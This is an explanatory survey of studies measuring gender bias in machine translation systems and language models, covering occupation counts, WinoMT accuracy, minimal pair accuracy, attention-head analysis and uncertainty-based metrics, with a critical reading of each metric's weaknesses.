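The team suggests that translations often resemble the labour market of decades ago, when women worked mainly in jobs such as nursing and cleaning. The translations of "secretary" don't fit that account, because secretarial work was already a women's job then. A simple masculine default explains them better.

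They also correlated the systems' choices with employment and with Shinar's stereotype ratings across 59 broader groups. A correlation of 1 would mean that the feminine share rises exactly in step with the other figure, and 0 would mean that the two are unrelated. For Claude in French, the correlation was 0.63 with employment and 0.69 with stereotypes. Stereotypes had the higher correlation in eleven of the twelve comparisons and tied in the other. This consistency suggests that models follow stereotypes more closely than actual employment, but the evidence is weak because the gaps are at most 0.13, there are only 59 groups, and the ratings are half a century old.

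### Why large scores can mislead

For the French secretaries, the masculine score is 7 and the feminine score is (0.20 − 0.90) / 0.90 = −0.78. Both scores describe the same translations, but the masculine score is further from zero because the formula divides by the small share of secretaries who are men.

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* shows how much this matters. It applied GRAPE to translations from Basque into Spanish and French, using employment figures for the Basque Country from July 2025. The table lists the five jobs with the highest masculine scores among those done mostly by women. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of masculine forms that each score implies.

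| Occupation | Women in the job | Masculine score, Spanish | Implied masculine forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housekeeper | 96.5% | 23.4 | 85% |
| Tailor | 92.7% | 12.4 | 98% |
| Receptionist | 89.3% | 7.7 | 93% |
| Cashier | 86.8% | 6.9 | 104% |
| Hairdresser | 86.2% | 5.9 | 95% |

The housekeeper's score is almost twice the tailor's, although the systems made tailors masculine more often. The cashier's score is impossible if 86.8 percent of cashiers are women, because a system that never used the feminine would score about 6.6. At least one of the two published figures must be wrong.

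The opposite distortion keeps feminine scores low for jobs done mainly by women. If 80 percent of nurses are women, a system that always made them feminine would score only 0.25. Nurse was the only job that several systems translated mostly as feminine, and its feminine score in Spanish was 0.18, which the Basque study calls very weak beside the masculine scores. GRAPE scores based on employment are therefore hard to compare between jobs unless the plain percentages are given too.

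### The same preference in two languages

Systems mostly have similar preferences in French and Greek, even though the two languages belong to different branches of the Indo-European family. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues correlated each system's feminine shares in French with its shares in Greek across occupations. The average correlation was 0.76, and Claude's was the highest at 0.89.

They suggest that a model may store one association between a job and a gender and use it for every language, or that French and Greek texts may contain similar associations. The counts can't distinguish between these explanations. The figures also depend heavily on a few jobs. If a system uses the masculine for nearly every job, its results will correlate well across languages as long as nurses and midwives are feminine in both.

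The larger NLLB model had the lowest correlation, 0.48, and its choices had little in common with those of the other systems. It used masculine forms the least of the models tested, but these results make it harder to call it the fairest, because its feminine forms may come from either a weaker masculine default or more erratic choices.

### What the counts leave out

GRAPE leaves out translations that don't show a gender. In this test they made up less than 15 percent on average, so including them would change little. Leaving them out could matter much more for a system that tries to avoid gender. Suppose 100 translations include 80 neutral, 19 masculine and one feminine. GRAPE would count only the 20 gendered ones and give a result of 95 percent masculine, the same as for a system that produced 95 masculine translations, five feminine and no neutral ones. The team leaves neutral translations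 to future work, partly because employment statistics have no neutral category to compare them with.

The texts are a bigger worry. Claude wrote them, translated them as one of the six systems and labelled the results. Its English may be tidier than what people usually translate, and few texts discuss one worker for a hundred words without revealing a gender. The expert review removed faulty examples but couldn't make the rest typical.

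The masculine default also appears when systems translate real writing, which suggests that it isn't a product of artificial texts. *GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025) used 1,000 Amazon product reviews, in which the person of ambiguous gender is the writer, "I". Translations into Russian and Serbian often have to show the writer's gender, and most systems entered for those languages in the 2025 WMT translation competition favoured masculine forms. Rescigno and colleagues also found that mBART, an encoder-decoder model, and TowerInstruct overused masculine forms when translating sentences from an existing English-Italian collection. Both tests cover far fewer than 436 kinds of job. Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining GAND*, have since built a collection for testing translation systems, made up of naturally occurring English sentences about people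 whose gender is ambiguous.

### Counts for newer models

The six systems are also old. Meta published M2M100 in 2020 and NLLB in 2022, and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet version is from October 2024. Later counts use fewer occupations but include some newer models.

Oprea (2025), in *GENDER RESOLUTION IN GOOGLE TRANSLATE AND CHATGPT*, used Google Translate and ChatGPT to translate 175 constructed sentences into five languages. ChatGPT offered alternatives in another gender more often than Google Translate, but its main translations tended to be masculine, much like Google's.

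Xu and Mendes (2026), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, took 120 sentences from WinoMT and looked at the person whose gender each sentence leaves open, such as the clerk in "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery". Half of the 120 nouns for these people are jobs that people associate with men, and half are jobs they associate with women.

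| System | Jobs associated with men: masculine | Jobs associated with women: feminine | All nouns: masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 60 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 62% |
| DeepL | 59 of 60 | 40 of 60 | 66% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 53 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46 of 60 | 41 of 60 | 54% |

Google Translate's masculine share of 62 percent is far below its 96 percent in French, but most of that difference probably comes from the choice of jobs. Jobs that people associate with women make up half of the nouns here but only a small part of the ISCO list. An overall masculine share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which occupations were tested.

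The sentences also contain a pronoun, which a system can link to the wrong noun. If the system takes "she" to mean the clerk, it will make the clerk a woman, and this will appear in the table as stereotyping. The test sentences make this error more likely because the pronoun always contradicts the stereotype for the person it refers to. The figures for stereotyped choices are therefore probably somewhat too high.

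The Basque study avoids this difficulty because Basque has no word for "he" or "she" that could affect the translation. It also tests newer models than the other counts do, namely GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, along with a dozen others. DeepSeek released its model at the end of September 2025 and the study appeared in March 2026, so the tests took place between those dates. The source isn't English, but the 1,827 sentences are adapted from WinoMT, and a Spanish or French translation needs a gender just as it does when the source is English.

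All of the systems favored masculine forms. GPT-5's choices had the highest correlation with Basque employment, 0.49 in Spanish, but the 2022 model NLLB, with 3.3 billion parameters, was nearly as high at 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 0.19. These correlations measure whether jobs with more women get more feminine forms, not whether the share of feminine forms matches the share of women. A system that used the feminine exactly a tenth as often as women hold each job would have a perfect correlation of 1.

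For housekeepers, GPT-5 and the NLLB model came closer to the real share of women, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp were among the furthest from it. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its result may not hold when it reasons for longer.

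## When context reveals the gender: how far the default overrides it

Counting masculine and feminine translations of sentences without a gender cue shows which gender a system favors by default. Sentences in which a pronoun reveals the gender also test how strong that default is, because only a strong default overrides the pronoun.

### WinoMT

Stanovsky and colleagues took the sentences for WinoMT from Winogender and WinoBias, two collections that other researchers had written to test whether programs can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", WinoMT scores only the translation of "librarian", because the sentence doesn't reveal the analyst's gender.

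Of the 3,888 sentences, about 1,820 have a masculine pronoun, about 1,820 a feminine one and 240 a neutral one. The 3,168 sentences from WinoBias form two matched sets. In the stereotypical set, the pronoun fits the job's majority gender in United States labor statistics, so the librarian is "she" and the mechanic is "he". The anti-stereotypical set swaps the pronouns.

People agreed on whom the pronoun meant about 95 percent of the time in tests of the original collections, but some of these sentences can be read more than one way. Xu and Mendes quote one of the harder ones, "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". "She" is presumably the developer, but could also be the designer.

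Scoring takes three steps and needs no human translation for comparison:

1. The system translates all the sentences.
2. A word-alignment program, *fast_align*, matches each English word to its translation, for example "librarian" to *bibliotecaria*.
3. A morphological analyser, a program that identifies grammatical features of words, determines the gender of the matched noun.

If the program finds no gender, it labels the noun "unknown", and the translation counts as wrong.

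The first results, from 2019, were poor. Google Translate got the gender right 63.6 percent of the time in French, 53.1 percent in Spanish and 39.6 percent in Italian. The best of the four commercial systems in Italian got 42.4 percent. The best score for any language was Microsoft Translator's 74.1 percent in German. All the systems did better on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, and nearly all did better on men than on women.

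### Why a correct gender can be luck

A system can score well on half of WinoMT without using the pronoun. If it always translates "librarian" as feminine, it will be right whenever the English pronoun is "she". The table shows three imaginary systems, assuming that half the jobs are associated with women and that every translation shows a gender.

| Imaginary system | Stereotypical set | Anti-stereotypical set | Both versions of a sentence right |
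|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Always follows the stereotype | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always follows the pronoun | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two systems both average 50 percent, although neither uses "he" or "she". Only the last column clearly separates them from the third.

That column is minimal pair accuracy, which Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, introduced for English to Italian. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ only in the pronoun. The measure is:

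Minimal pair accuracy = pairs with the right gender in both sentences / all pairs

The correct Italian for "the librarian" is *la bibliotecaria* when the English has "she" and *il bibliotecario* when it has "he". All three encoder-decoder models in the study translated both correctly. NLLB-200 wrote *L'analista ha consultato la bibliotecaria perché sa molto di libri* for the sentence with "she" and changed only the article and noun for the one with "he". Italian usually leaves out subject pronouns, so *sa* ("knows") has no "she" or "he" before it, and only the article and noun show the librarian's gender.

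For "mechanic", however, none of the three models produced the feminine *la meccanica* when the English had "she". They translated the "he" version correctly, but the pair counts as a failure because they would have used the masculine anyway.

### Results for English to Italian

In their later study of decoder-only models, Manna and colleagues added a second measure, Prior Bias. It uses their "they" versions of the WinoMT sentences, such as "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair". They counted masculine and feminine translations, leaving out those with no detectable gender. WinoMT has about as many jobs associated with women as with men, so about 50 percent of the counted translations would be masculine if a system followed stereotypes alone.

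They compared three seven-billion-parameter models. Llama2 is a general language model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama2 after further training on text that includes translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which is training on examples of tasks and good responses. The table also includes the three older encoder-decoder models, which have no Prior Bias figures.

| Model | Right with "he" | Right with "she" | Minimal pair accuracy | Prior Bias, masculine |
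|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| OPUS-MT | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% | – |
| NLLB-200, 600 million | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% | – |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | – |

Llama2 used feminine nouns for fewer than a quarter of the women, even though each of these sentences contains a feminine pronoun. TowerBase was no better. The newer decoder-only design gave no advantage in itself, since mBART, an encoder-decoder model from 2020, had the highest minimal pair accuracy of the six models.

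The overall WinoMT scores are 48.9 percent for Llama2, 47.4 for TowerBase and 58.6 for TowerInstruct, a little lower than the table suggests. These totals fit the separate figures for "he" and "she" only if the 240 sentences with a neutral pronoun always count as wrong. A perfect system would then score about 94 percent, and choosing masculine or feminine at random would score about 47.

The published figures also show how often a model got exactly one sentence of a pair right. This share is the accuracy on the stereotypical set plus the accuracy on the anti-stereotypical set, minus twice the minimal pair accuracy. It is 78.7 percent for Llama2 (64.8 + 40.1 − 26.2) and 52.2 percent for TowerInstruct. This happens when the gender in the translation stays the same whichever pronoun the English has, though a few of these pairs will instead contain a translation with no detectable gender.

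Splitting the results by job shows where the pronoun fails:

| Model | "He", men's job | "He", women's job | "She", women's job | "She", men's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 90.2% | 70.2% | 39.5% | 9.9% |
| TowerBase | 88.5% | 64.7% | 41.9% | 8.4% |
| TowerInstruct | 86.5% | 58.4% | 65.4% | 40.9% |
| OPUS-MT | 77.3% | 59.1% | 34.1% | 9.2% |
| NLLB-200, 600 million | 87.4% | 70.4% | 62.5% | 24.2% |
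| mBART | 92.2% | 71.9% | 61.0% | 35.9% |

Here "men's jobs" and "women's jobs" mean jobs held mostly by men or mostly by women in the United States. Llama2 chose the correct gender for 70 percent of the men in women's jobs but only 10 percent of the women in men's jobs. It used the feminine for just 40 percent of the women in women's jobs, even though both the pronoun and the stereotype favored it. A system that followed only stereotypes would have got all of those right, so the masculine default must be causing many of the errors.

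For the same reason, women's jobs, such as librarian, made up 73 percent of the pairs Llama2 got right and 82 percent of those OPUS-MT got right. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly.

TowerInstruct's accuracy was 28.7 points higher than Llama2's for women but 7.9 points lower for men, and the largest loss was for men in women's jobs. Some of this loss may not be real mistranslation, because the share of translations labelled "unknown" also rose, from 9.4 to 12.8 percent. But a model whose default has moved towards the feminine will also get more men wrong, and TowerInstruct's Prior Bias did fall by ten points.

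Many studies report a simpler figure, the gap in accuracy between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sets, but it can be misleading. OPUS-MT has the smallest gap of the six models, 21.5 points, but by far the lowest minimal pair accuracy. TowerInstruct has a slightly larger gap than Llama2 but gets nearly three times as many pairs right.

*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) used this gap to compare more capable models, counting smaller gaps as fairer. In Italian, the gap was 15.5 points for OpenAI's o4-mini, 23.7 for Claude Sonnet 4, 26.5 for GPT-4.1 and 27.3 for DeepSeek-V3. It was 33.6 points for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 46.8 for one with eight billion, which probably doesn't mean that the smaller model handles pronouns better. The result for o4-mini is more encouraging. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering,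 and it had the smallest gap in six of the seven languages. A model that strong is unlikely to have achieved this by ignoring the pronoun, though minimal pair accuracy would show whether it did.

Speech translation has a similar problem. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) used WinoST, a spoken version of WinoMT, and found that systems with a larger gap between the genders also tended to have a larger gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences (correlation 0.54).

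### An illustration: adding a default and a cue

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps to explain these patterns, though nobody has shown that translation models work this way.

Suppose a model would make a certain noun masculine with probability *p* if there were no cue. The log-odds of the masculine are then *b* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This is zero when the two genders are equally likely, positive when the masculine is likelier and negative when the feminine is. Let "he" add a fixed amount *c* to the log-odds and let "she" subtract the same amount:

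- log-odds of masculine with "he" = *b* + *c*
- log-odds of masculine with "she" = *b* − *c*

With *c* = 2, four nouns with different defaults come out as follows.

| Noun | Masculine with no cue | *b* | Masculine with "he" | Masculine with "she" | Pair right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 95% | 2.94 | 99% | 72% | No |
| Doctor | 80% | 1.39 | 97% | 35% | Yes |
| Librarian | 30% | −0.85 | 76% | 5% | Yes |
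| Nurse | 5% | −2.94 | 28% | 1% | No |

The last column assumes that the system always picks the likelier gender. For the mechanic, "she" cuts the masculine probability from 95 to 72 percent, so the system still outputs *il meccanico*. The system translates a pair correctly only when the cue is stronger than the default, whichever gender the default favors. Here, that means a default between 12 and 88 percent masculine.

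A general masculine default would add to *b* for every noun. This would make it harder for "she" to change the translation of "mechanic", but it would move "nurse" towards the middle, where "he" can change the result. That would explain why most correct pairs involve women's jobs.

An experiment from the original WinoMT study fits the idea that cues add up. Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before nouns referring to women and "handsome" before nouns referring to men. Google Translate had rendered a female baker as *el panadero* in Spanish, but it rendered the "pretty baker" as *la panadera bonita*. Accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5 percent in Spanish and from 37.7 to 48.9 percent in Russian. The adjective gave a human reader no new information about the baker's gender, which was already clear from "she", but it added another feminine cue.

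The illustration also implies that a model can get better at using pronouns without losing its default. If *c* rises from 2 to 3, all four pairs come out right although no default has changed. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* when they compared Gemma2, a general model from Google, with TowerPlus, a translation model built on it.

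| Target language | Minimal pair accuracy, Gemma2 | TowerPlus | Prior Bias (masculine), Gemma2 | TowerPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10.2% | 64.3% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Spanish | 20.4% | 87.0% | 87.4% | 92.8% |
| French | 10.4% | 70.5% | 83.7% | 90.6% |
| German | 23.9% | 79.9% | 86.1% | 89.4% |

TowerPlus had the highest minimal pair accuracy of the five models tested and also the strongest masculine default. So a model can learn to use pronouns without the fall in Prior Bias seen from Llama2 to TowerInstruct. A system can therefore be accurate about the women a text identifies and still translate almost every doctor whose gender is unspecified as a man.

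### What attention weights reveal

Researchers have also looked inside the models for where the pronoun has its effect. A Transformer combines information from different words through components called attention heads. When the model generates a token, each head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and passes on a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Llama2 has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

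Manna and colleagues measured how much weight each head gave to "she" while the model was generating the Italian article and noun. They used 195 pairs for each model, all translated correctly. Most heads gave the pronoun almost no weight, but a few in the middle layers gave it a good deal. Head 10 in layer 15 gave it a weight of 0.11 in Llama2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. When the models were generating the other person in the sentence, such as the analyst, the weight was at most 0.04. These heads therefore seem to link the pronoun to the right person rather than respond to any pronoun.

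Such measurements are correlational. They show that a head gives weight to "she" when the translation is correct, but not that this weight makes the translation correct. The information may reach the output by another route, and a head can give a token a large weight while passing on little that affects the result. Weight and accuracy also did not rise together. Most of the increase in head 10's weight came between Llama2 and TowerBase, while minimal pair accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy rose only with TowerInstruct, when the weight barely changed. Manna and colleagues suggest that TowerBase had learned to detect the cue and that instruction tuning trained the model to use it, which is plausible but hard to confirm from attention weights.

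In a 2025 study of encoder-decoder models, Manna and colleagues found more concentrated attention to feminine pronouns than to masculine ones, but most of their correct pairs involved jobs stereotyped as female. In those pairs "she" always matches the stereotype and "he" always contradicts it, so the difference in attention could come from whether the gender was expected rather than from the pronoun itself.

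Switching heads off gives causal evidence, and Manna and colleagues did this in their study of TowerPlus. They ranked the heads by the weight they gave to the pronoun, set the output of the top-ranked ones to zero, and checked whether the likelier article changed gender. They again used only examples that the full model had got right. The results for Italian were:

| Model | Heads switched off | Feminine became masculine | Masculine became feminine |
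|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 4 of 1,024 | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| GemmaX2 | 12 of 672 | 49.6% | 8.2% |
| TowerPlus | 7 of 672 | 27.2% | 0.6% |

In TowerInstruct, a handful of heads evidently carry much of the information that a person is a woman. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference, so the loss of feminine forms doesn't come from general damage to the model. French and Spanish gave similar results. TowerPlus lost far fewer feminine forms, probably because other heads also carry the information indirectly, which a ranking by direct attention to the pronoun would miss.

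Manna and colleagues interpret the lopsided result as a correction mechanism, in which the model needs an explicit cue to move away from a masculine default. The evidence supports this, but it doesn't show that these heads carry only feminine cues. In the log-odds illustration, "he" and "she" are equally strong cues, yet removing both would still produce a lopsided result because each noun would fall back on its default. Since most defaults are masculine, most nouns referring to women would switch to masculine translations, while most nouns referring to men would keep theirs.

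The breakdown by job fits this reading. GemmaX2's Italian translations used masculine forms for 69.8 percent of women in men's jobs and 31.3 percent of women in women's jobs. They used feminine forms for 15.6 percent of men in women's jobs and for no men in men's jobs. Separately, average attention to "she" was higher than to "he" in every model and language tested, which suggests that the models treat the two pronouns differently.

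### Errors in the gender labels

All these scores depend on a program finding the right Italian noun and identifying its gender. Stanovsky and colleagues checked their method against native speakers, who judged 100 translations for each system and language. The program agreed with them 87 percent of the time on average, and the speakers agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement came from the languages themselves. Hebrew, for example, normally spells the masculine and feminine words for "baker" the same way.

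In *Rethinking Gender Annotation for Bias Evaluation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove (2026) tested the labels more closely. They translated 500 WinoMT sentences into Italian with both Llama2 and TowerInstruct, and had a linguist label the gender in the 1,000 translations. The linguist looked only at the article and the noun, and chose "unknown" if these didn't show a gender, as with *l'assistente* ("the assistant") or *l'insegnante* ("the teacher"). About 12 percent of Llama2's translations and 11 percent of TowerInstruct's were labeled "unknown".

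They compared the linguist's labels with those from the WinoMT program and from Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba. The F1 score in the last column combines the share of truly "unknown" nouns that the method found with the share of its "unknown" labels that were right.

| Translations by | Labelling method | Agreement with the linguist | F1 for "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | WinoMT program | 92% | 0.67 |
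| Llama2 | Qwen3-8B | 90% | 0.40 |
| Llama2 | Qwen3-8B with examples | 92% | 0.50 |
| TowerInstruct | WinoMT program | 88% | 0.63 |
| TowerInstruct | Qwen3-8B | 91% | 0.45 |
| TowerInstruct | Qwen3-8B with examples | 92% | 0.57 |

Overall agreement is about the same for both methods, but they fail in different ways. Qwen3-8B tends to assign a gender where there is none. Of roughly 60 nouns in Llama2's translations that showed no gender, it labelled about 44 masculine or feminine. Giving it three examples of each label reduced that number only to about 39, and its written reasoning was unreliable. In one case, the reasoning was that *assistente* is feminine because it ends in *-e*, but Italian nouns of both genders can have that ending.

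This failure matters for other studies that use language models as labellers. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues validated Claude's labels for GRAPE on texts whose gender they had fixed in advance. Such a check can't show whether a model assigns a gender to a noun that shows none.

The WinoMT program more often makes the opposite mistake, labelling a noun "unknown" when its gender is clear, because it has matched the wrong word or failed to analyse the right one. The published error rates imply that this happened in about 35 of TowerInstruct's 500 translations and 17 of Llama2's. Each case counts as a wrong gender, so TowerInstruct is penalised about twice as often as Llama2 for the program's mistakes. The scores may therefore slightly understate TowerInstruct's advantage over Llama2.

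Nouns that show no gender distort the scores even when they are labeled correctly. A system that never gets a gender wrong but uses words like *l'assistente* in 11 of every 100 sentences would score 89 percent on WinoMT. In minimal pair accuracy, every pair with such a noun would fail because neither sentence has a gender to check. Prior Bias is less affected because it leaves these translations out.

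Not all such translations should count as correct, though. One reads *Il supervisore criticò l'assistente perché ha commesso degli errori* ("The supervisor criticised the assistant because they made mistakes"). It gives no one the wrong gender, but it omits the assistant's gender, which the English original indicated with "he" or "she".

Sometimes a word later in the sentence reveals the gender, but neither the program nor the linguist was supposed to consider it. In *Il meccanico chiese l'assistente perché era l'unico che poteva aiutarlo*, the masculine *l'unico* ("the only one") indicates that the assistant is a man. The linguist still labelled the gender "unknown", which was correct under the study's rules but would not reflect what a reader understands.

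In July 2026, ChatGPT still translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" as *la governante*, which Manna and colleagues use as their main example of an ignored cue. They expect the masculine form *il governante*, but in ordinary Italian that means a ruler, so a careful translator would have to choose another word, such as *il domestico*. ChatGPT did get the man's gender wrong, but this example tests its vocabulary as well as its use of the pronoun. "Librarian" is a much fairer test because its masculine and feminine forms are both ordinary Italian words.

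## Measuring whether a model is uncertain when it should be

Staliūnaitė and colleagues measure the spread of the probabilities behind a model's translations, whereas accuracy scores and counts of masculine forms describe only the finished translations. They set two conditions for an unbiased model. When the English reveals a person's gender, the model should give a higher probability to the correct form than to the incorrect one. When the English leaves the gender open, the model should be less certain than when the gender is clear.

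Earlier work on translation mostly treated uncertainty as a sign of a poor translation. Under the second condition, a model is at fault if it is certain when translating an ambiguous person noun.

### Surprisal and entropy

Surprisal measures how unexpected an outcome is. An outcome with probability *p* has a surprisal of −ln *p*, which is zero if the outcome is certain and grows as it becomes less likely. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

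H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose a model translates "doctor" as masculine with a probability of 90 percent and as feminine with 10 percent. The masculine has a surprisal of 0.105 and the feminine 2.303, so the entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325.

| Masculine/feminine split | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 |
| 60/40 | 0.673 |
| 90/10 | 0.325 |
| 100/0 | 0 |

With two genders, entropy can't exceed 0.693. A 60/40 split between masculine and feminine comes close to that, even though a system that always picks the likelier gender would never produce a feminine form. Entropy also doesn't show which gender is likelier, since 10/90 scores the same as 90/10.

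### Separating gender from wording

Whole sentences also vary in wording, and plain entropy counts every wording as a separate outcome. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", three answers with one meaning. Staliūnaitė and colleagues applied three measures to their 128 sampled translations of each sentence, and each measure handles wording differently:

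- **Gender entropy** groups the translations by the gender of the person noun, which a grammar program identifies. If 96 are masculine and 32 feminine, the split is 75/25 and the entropy is 0.56.
- **Semantic entropy**, the measure from Farquhar and colleagues, groups translations that mean the same. Two sentences belong together if a separate model judges that each implies the other. *El médico* and *la médica* should then end up in different groups.
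- **Similarity-sensitive entropy** has no groups. It gives each pair of translations a similarity between 0 and 1.

Cheng and Vlachos (2024), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation with Similarity-Sensitive Entropy*, adapted the third measure from ecology, where it describes how diverse a set of species is while allowing for how alike they are. The surprisal of a translation *y* becomes:

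I(*y*) = −ln(average similarity between *y* and the model's translations)

The entropy is again the average surprisal. Suppose half the translations are *El médico terminó el turno* and half are *La médica terminó el turno*, and the similarity between the two sentences is 0.9. Each translation has a similarity of 1 to its own half and 0.9 to the other, an average of 0.95. The entropy is therefore −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, which is close to zero even though the genders are evenly split.

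To prevent this, Cheng and Vlachos raise every similarity to a power. With a power of 20, a similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.12, and the entropy in the example rises to 0.58. Staliūnaitė and colleagues chose the power that made the scores correlate best with the entropy of the nouns' gender labels. But a high power magnifies differences in wording as well as in gender.

Similarity-sensitive entropy does have one clear advantage over gender entropy, which is that it can detect variation in gender outside the noun. In the Russian translations about a courier, the noun was always masculine but the verb was sometimes feminine. Gender entropy was 0.00, while similarity-sensitive entropy was 0.65.

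### Two relative scores

For the first condition, Staliūnaitė and colleagues compare the surprisal of a correct translation with that of an incorrect one:

ΔI = [I(correct) − I(incorrect)] / ½[I(correct) + I(incorrect)]

If the correct translation has a surprisal of 8 and the incorrect one 10, ΔI is −2/9, or −0.22. A lower score is better, and the score always lies between −2 and 2. The team hired professionals to translate 100 WinoMT sentences into Spanish, French, Ukrainian and Russian, once with a masculine noun and once with a feminine one.

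For the second condition, they compare entropies:

ΔH = [H(gender clear) − H(ambiguous)] / ½[H(gender clear) + H(ambiguous)]

Here too, a negative score is desirable, because it means the translations vary more when the gender is ambiguous. In WinoMT, the clear sentences use "he" or "she" and the ambiguous ones use "they".

### Surprisal and gender accuracy

The next table shows each model's accuracy on sentences with a gender cue and its relative surprisal, calculated with the similarity-sensitive measure. Tower+ 9B is the translation model that Manna and colleagues call TowerPlus. OPUS-MT and M2M100 are older models.

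| Target language | OPUS-MT | M2M100 | Tower+ 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68.0%, −0.10 | 70.8%, −0.13 | 86.9%, −0.30 |
| French | 64.3%, −0.04 | 61.7%, −0.07 | 75.8%, −0.27 |
| Ukrainian | 45.3%, −0.03 | 47.8%, −0.02 | 57.6%, −0.12 |
| Russian | 48.6%, 0.00 | 48.5%, −0.03 | 51.4%, −0.09 |

Together with a debiased version of OPUS-MT, this makes 16 model-language pairs. Across them, relative surprisal had a Spearman rank correlation of −0.84 with accuracy, so more accurate pairs mostly had lower relative surprisal. The probability of the whole sentence had zero correlation with accuracy.

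Much of this agreement comes from large differences between models and between languages. Tower+ is clearly the best model in every language, and all models do better in Spanish and French than in Ukrainian and Russian. Within a single language, the older models' scores differ by at most 0.04 and often don't follow accuracy. An earlier version of the study, *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), did not include Tower+ and still found a correlation of −0.78, but differences between languages could largely explain it. The measure can identify a much better model, but these results are weak evidence that it can rank similar ones.

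Semantic entropy gave a correlation of only −0.42, which could be due to chance with so few pairs. The model that judges meaning may have missed changes in gender. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* that standard models of this kind missed small differences between translations, such as that between "Fully enclosed space" and "All enclosed space". They trained a replacement on sentence pairs that GPT-4.1 had labelled.

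On mGeNTE, a test set for gender-neutral translation, even the similarity-sensitive measure had no significant correlation with accuracy (−0.40). Staliūnaitė and colleagues point out that the "incorrect" translations there are neutral wordings, which are less usual when the gender is clear but not ungrammatical. There is little reason to expect a model to assign them low probability. The formula also can't produce values above 2, yet several published scores are higher, including 4.53 for Tower+ in Spanish. The mGeNTE result is therefore weak evidence about whether the measure works.

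### Entropy when the gender is open

The second condition gave a less consistent picture on WinoMT:

| Target language | Model | Similarity-sensitive entropy, clear / ambiguous | ΔH | Gender entropy, clear / ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | OPUS-MT | 1.23 / 1.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Spanish | M2M100 | 1.79 / 1.45 | 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Spanish | Tower+ 9B | 1.67 / 1.82 | −0.09 | – |
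| French | OPUS-MT | 1.79 / 1.43 | 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.08 |
| French | M2M100 | 3.22 / 2.78 | 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.17 |
| French | Tower+ 9B | 2.72 / 3.46 | −0.24 | – |
| Ukrainian | OPUS-MT | 1.96 / 2.16 | −0.10 | 0.20 / 0.14 |
| Ukrainian | M2M100 | 2.05 / 2.28 | −0.11 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Ukrainian | Tower+ 9B | 4.12 / 4.85 | −0.16 | – |
| Russian | OPUS-MT | 1.56 / 1.68 | −0.07 | 0.12 / 0.03 |
| Russian | M2M100 | 1.83 / 2.29 | −0.22 | 0.15 / 0.10 |
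| Russian | Tower+ 9B | 3.15 / 3.63 | −0.14 | – |

The ΔH column applies the formula to the two similarity-sensitive entropies beside it. The published values for the older models differ slightly from these, and those for Tower+ are just one entropy minus the other, which gives −0.74 in French instead of −0.24. The study contrasts that 0.74 with a largest value of 0.25 on mGeNTE and suggests that the gap reflects weaker stereotypes in mGeNTE, but the gap disappears when the formula is applied to both.

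Tower+ was more uncertain about ambiguous sentences in all four languages, as the second condition requires. OPUS-MT and M2M100 were less uncertain about them in Spanish and French but more uncertain in Ukrainian and Russian, where their gender accuracy was lower. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that a model can translate well without being uncertain when it should be.

Gender entropy, which measures how much the noun's gender varies, was lower for ambiguous sentences than for unambiguous ones in both older models and all four languages. This is probably because "she" shifts some translations away from the masculine default, producing a mixture of genders, while "they" does not. OPUS-MT's average entropy of 0.13 for ambiguous sentences translated into Spanish is about what a 97/3 split would give. The study has no gender entropy figures for Tower+.

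The two measures therefore give different results for Ukrainian and Russian. Some of the extra variation there may be in the gender of verbs, which gender entropy doesn't capture. Some may be unrelated to gender. For example, English "they" can be plural, so translations may vary between a singular and a plural verb, a choice that doesn't arise with "he" or "she".

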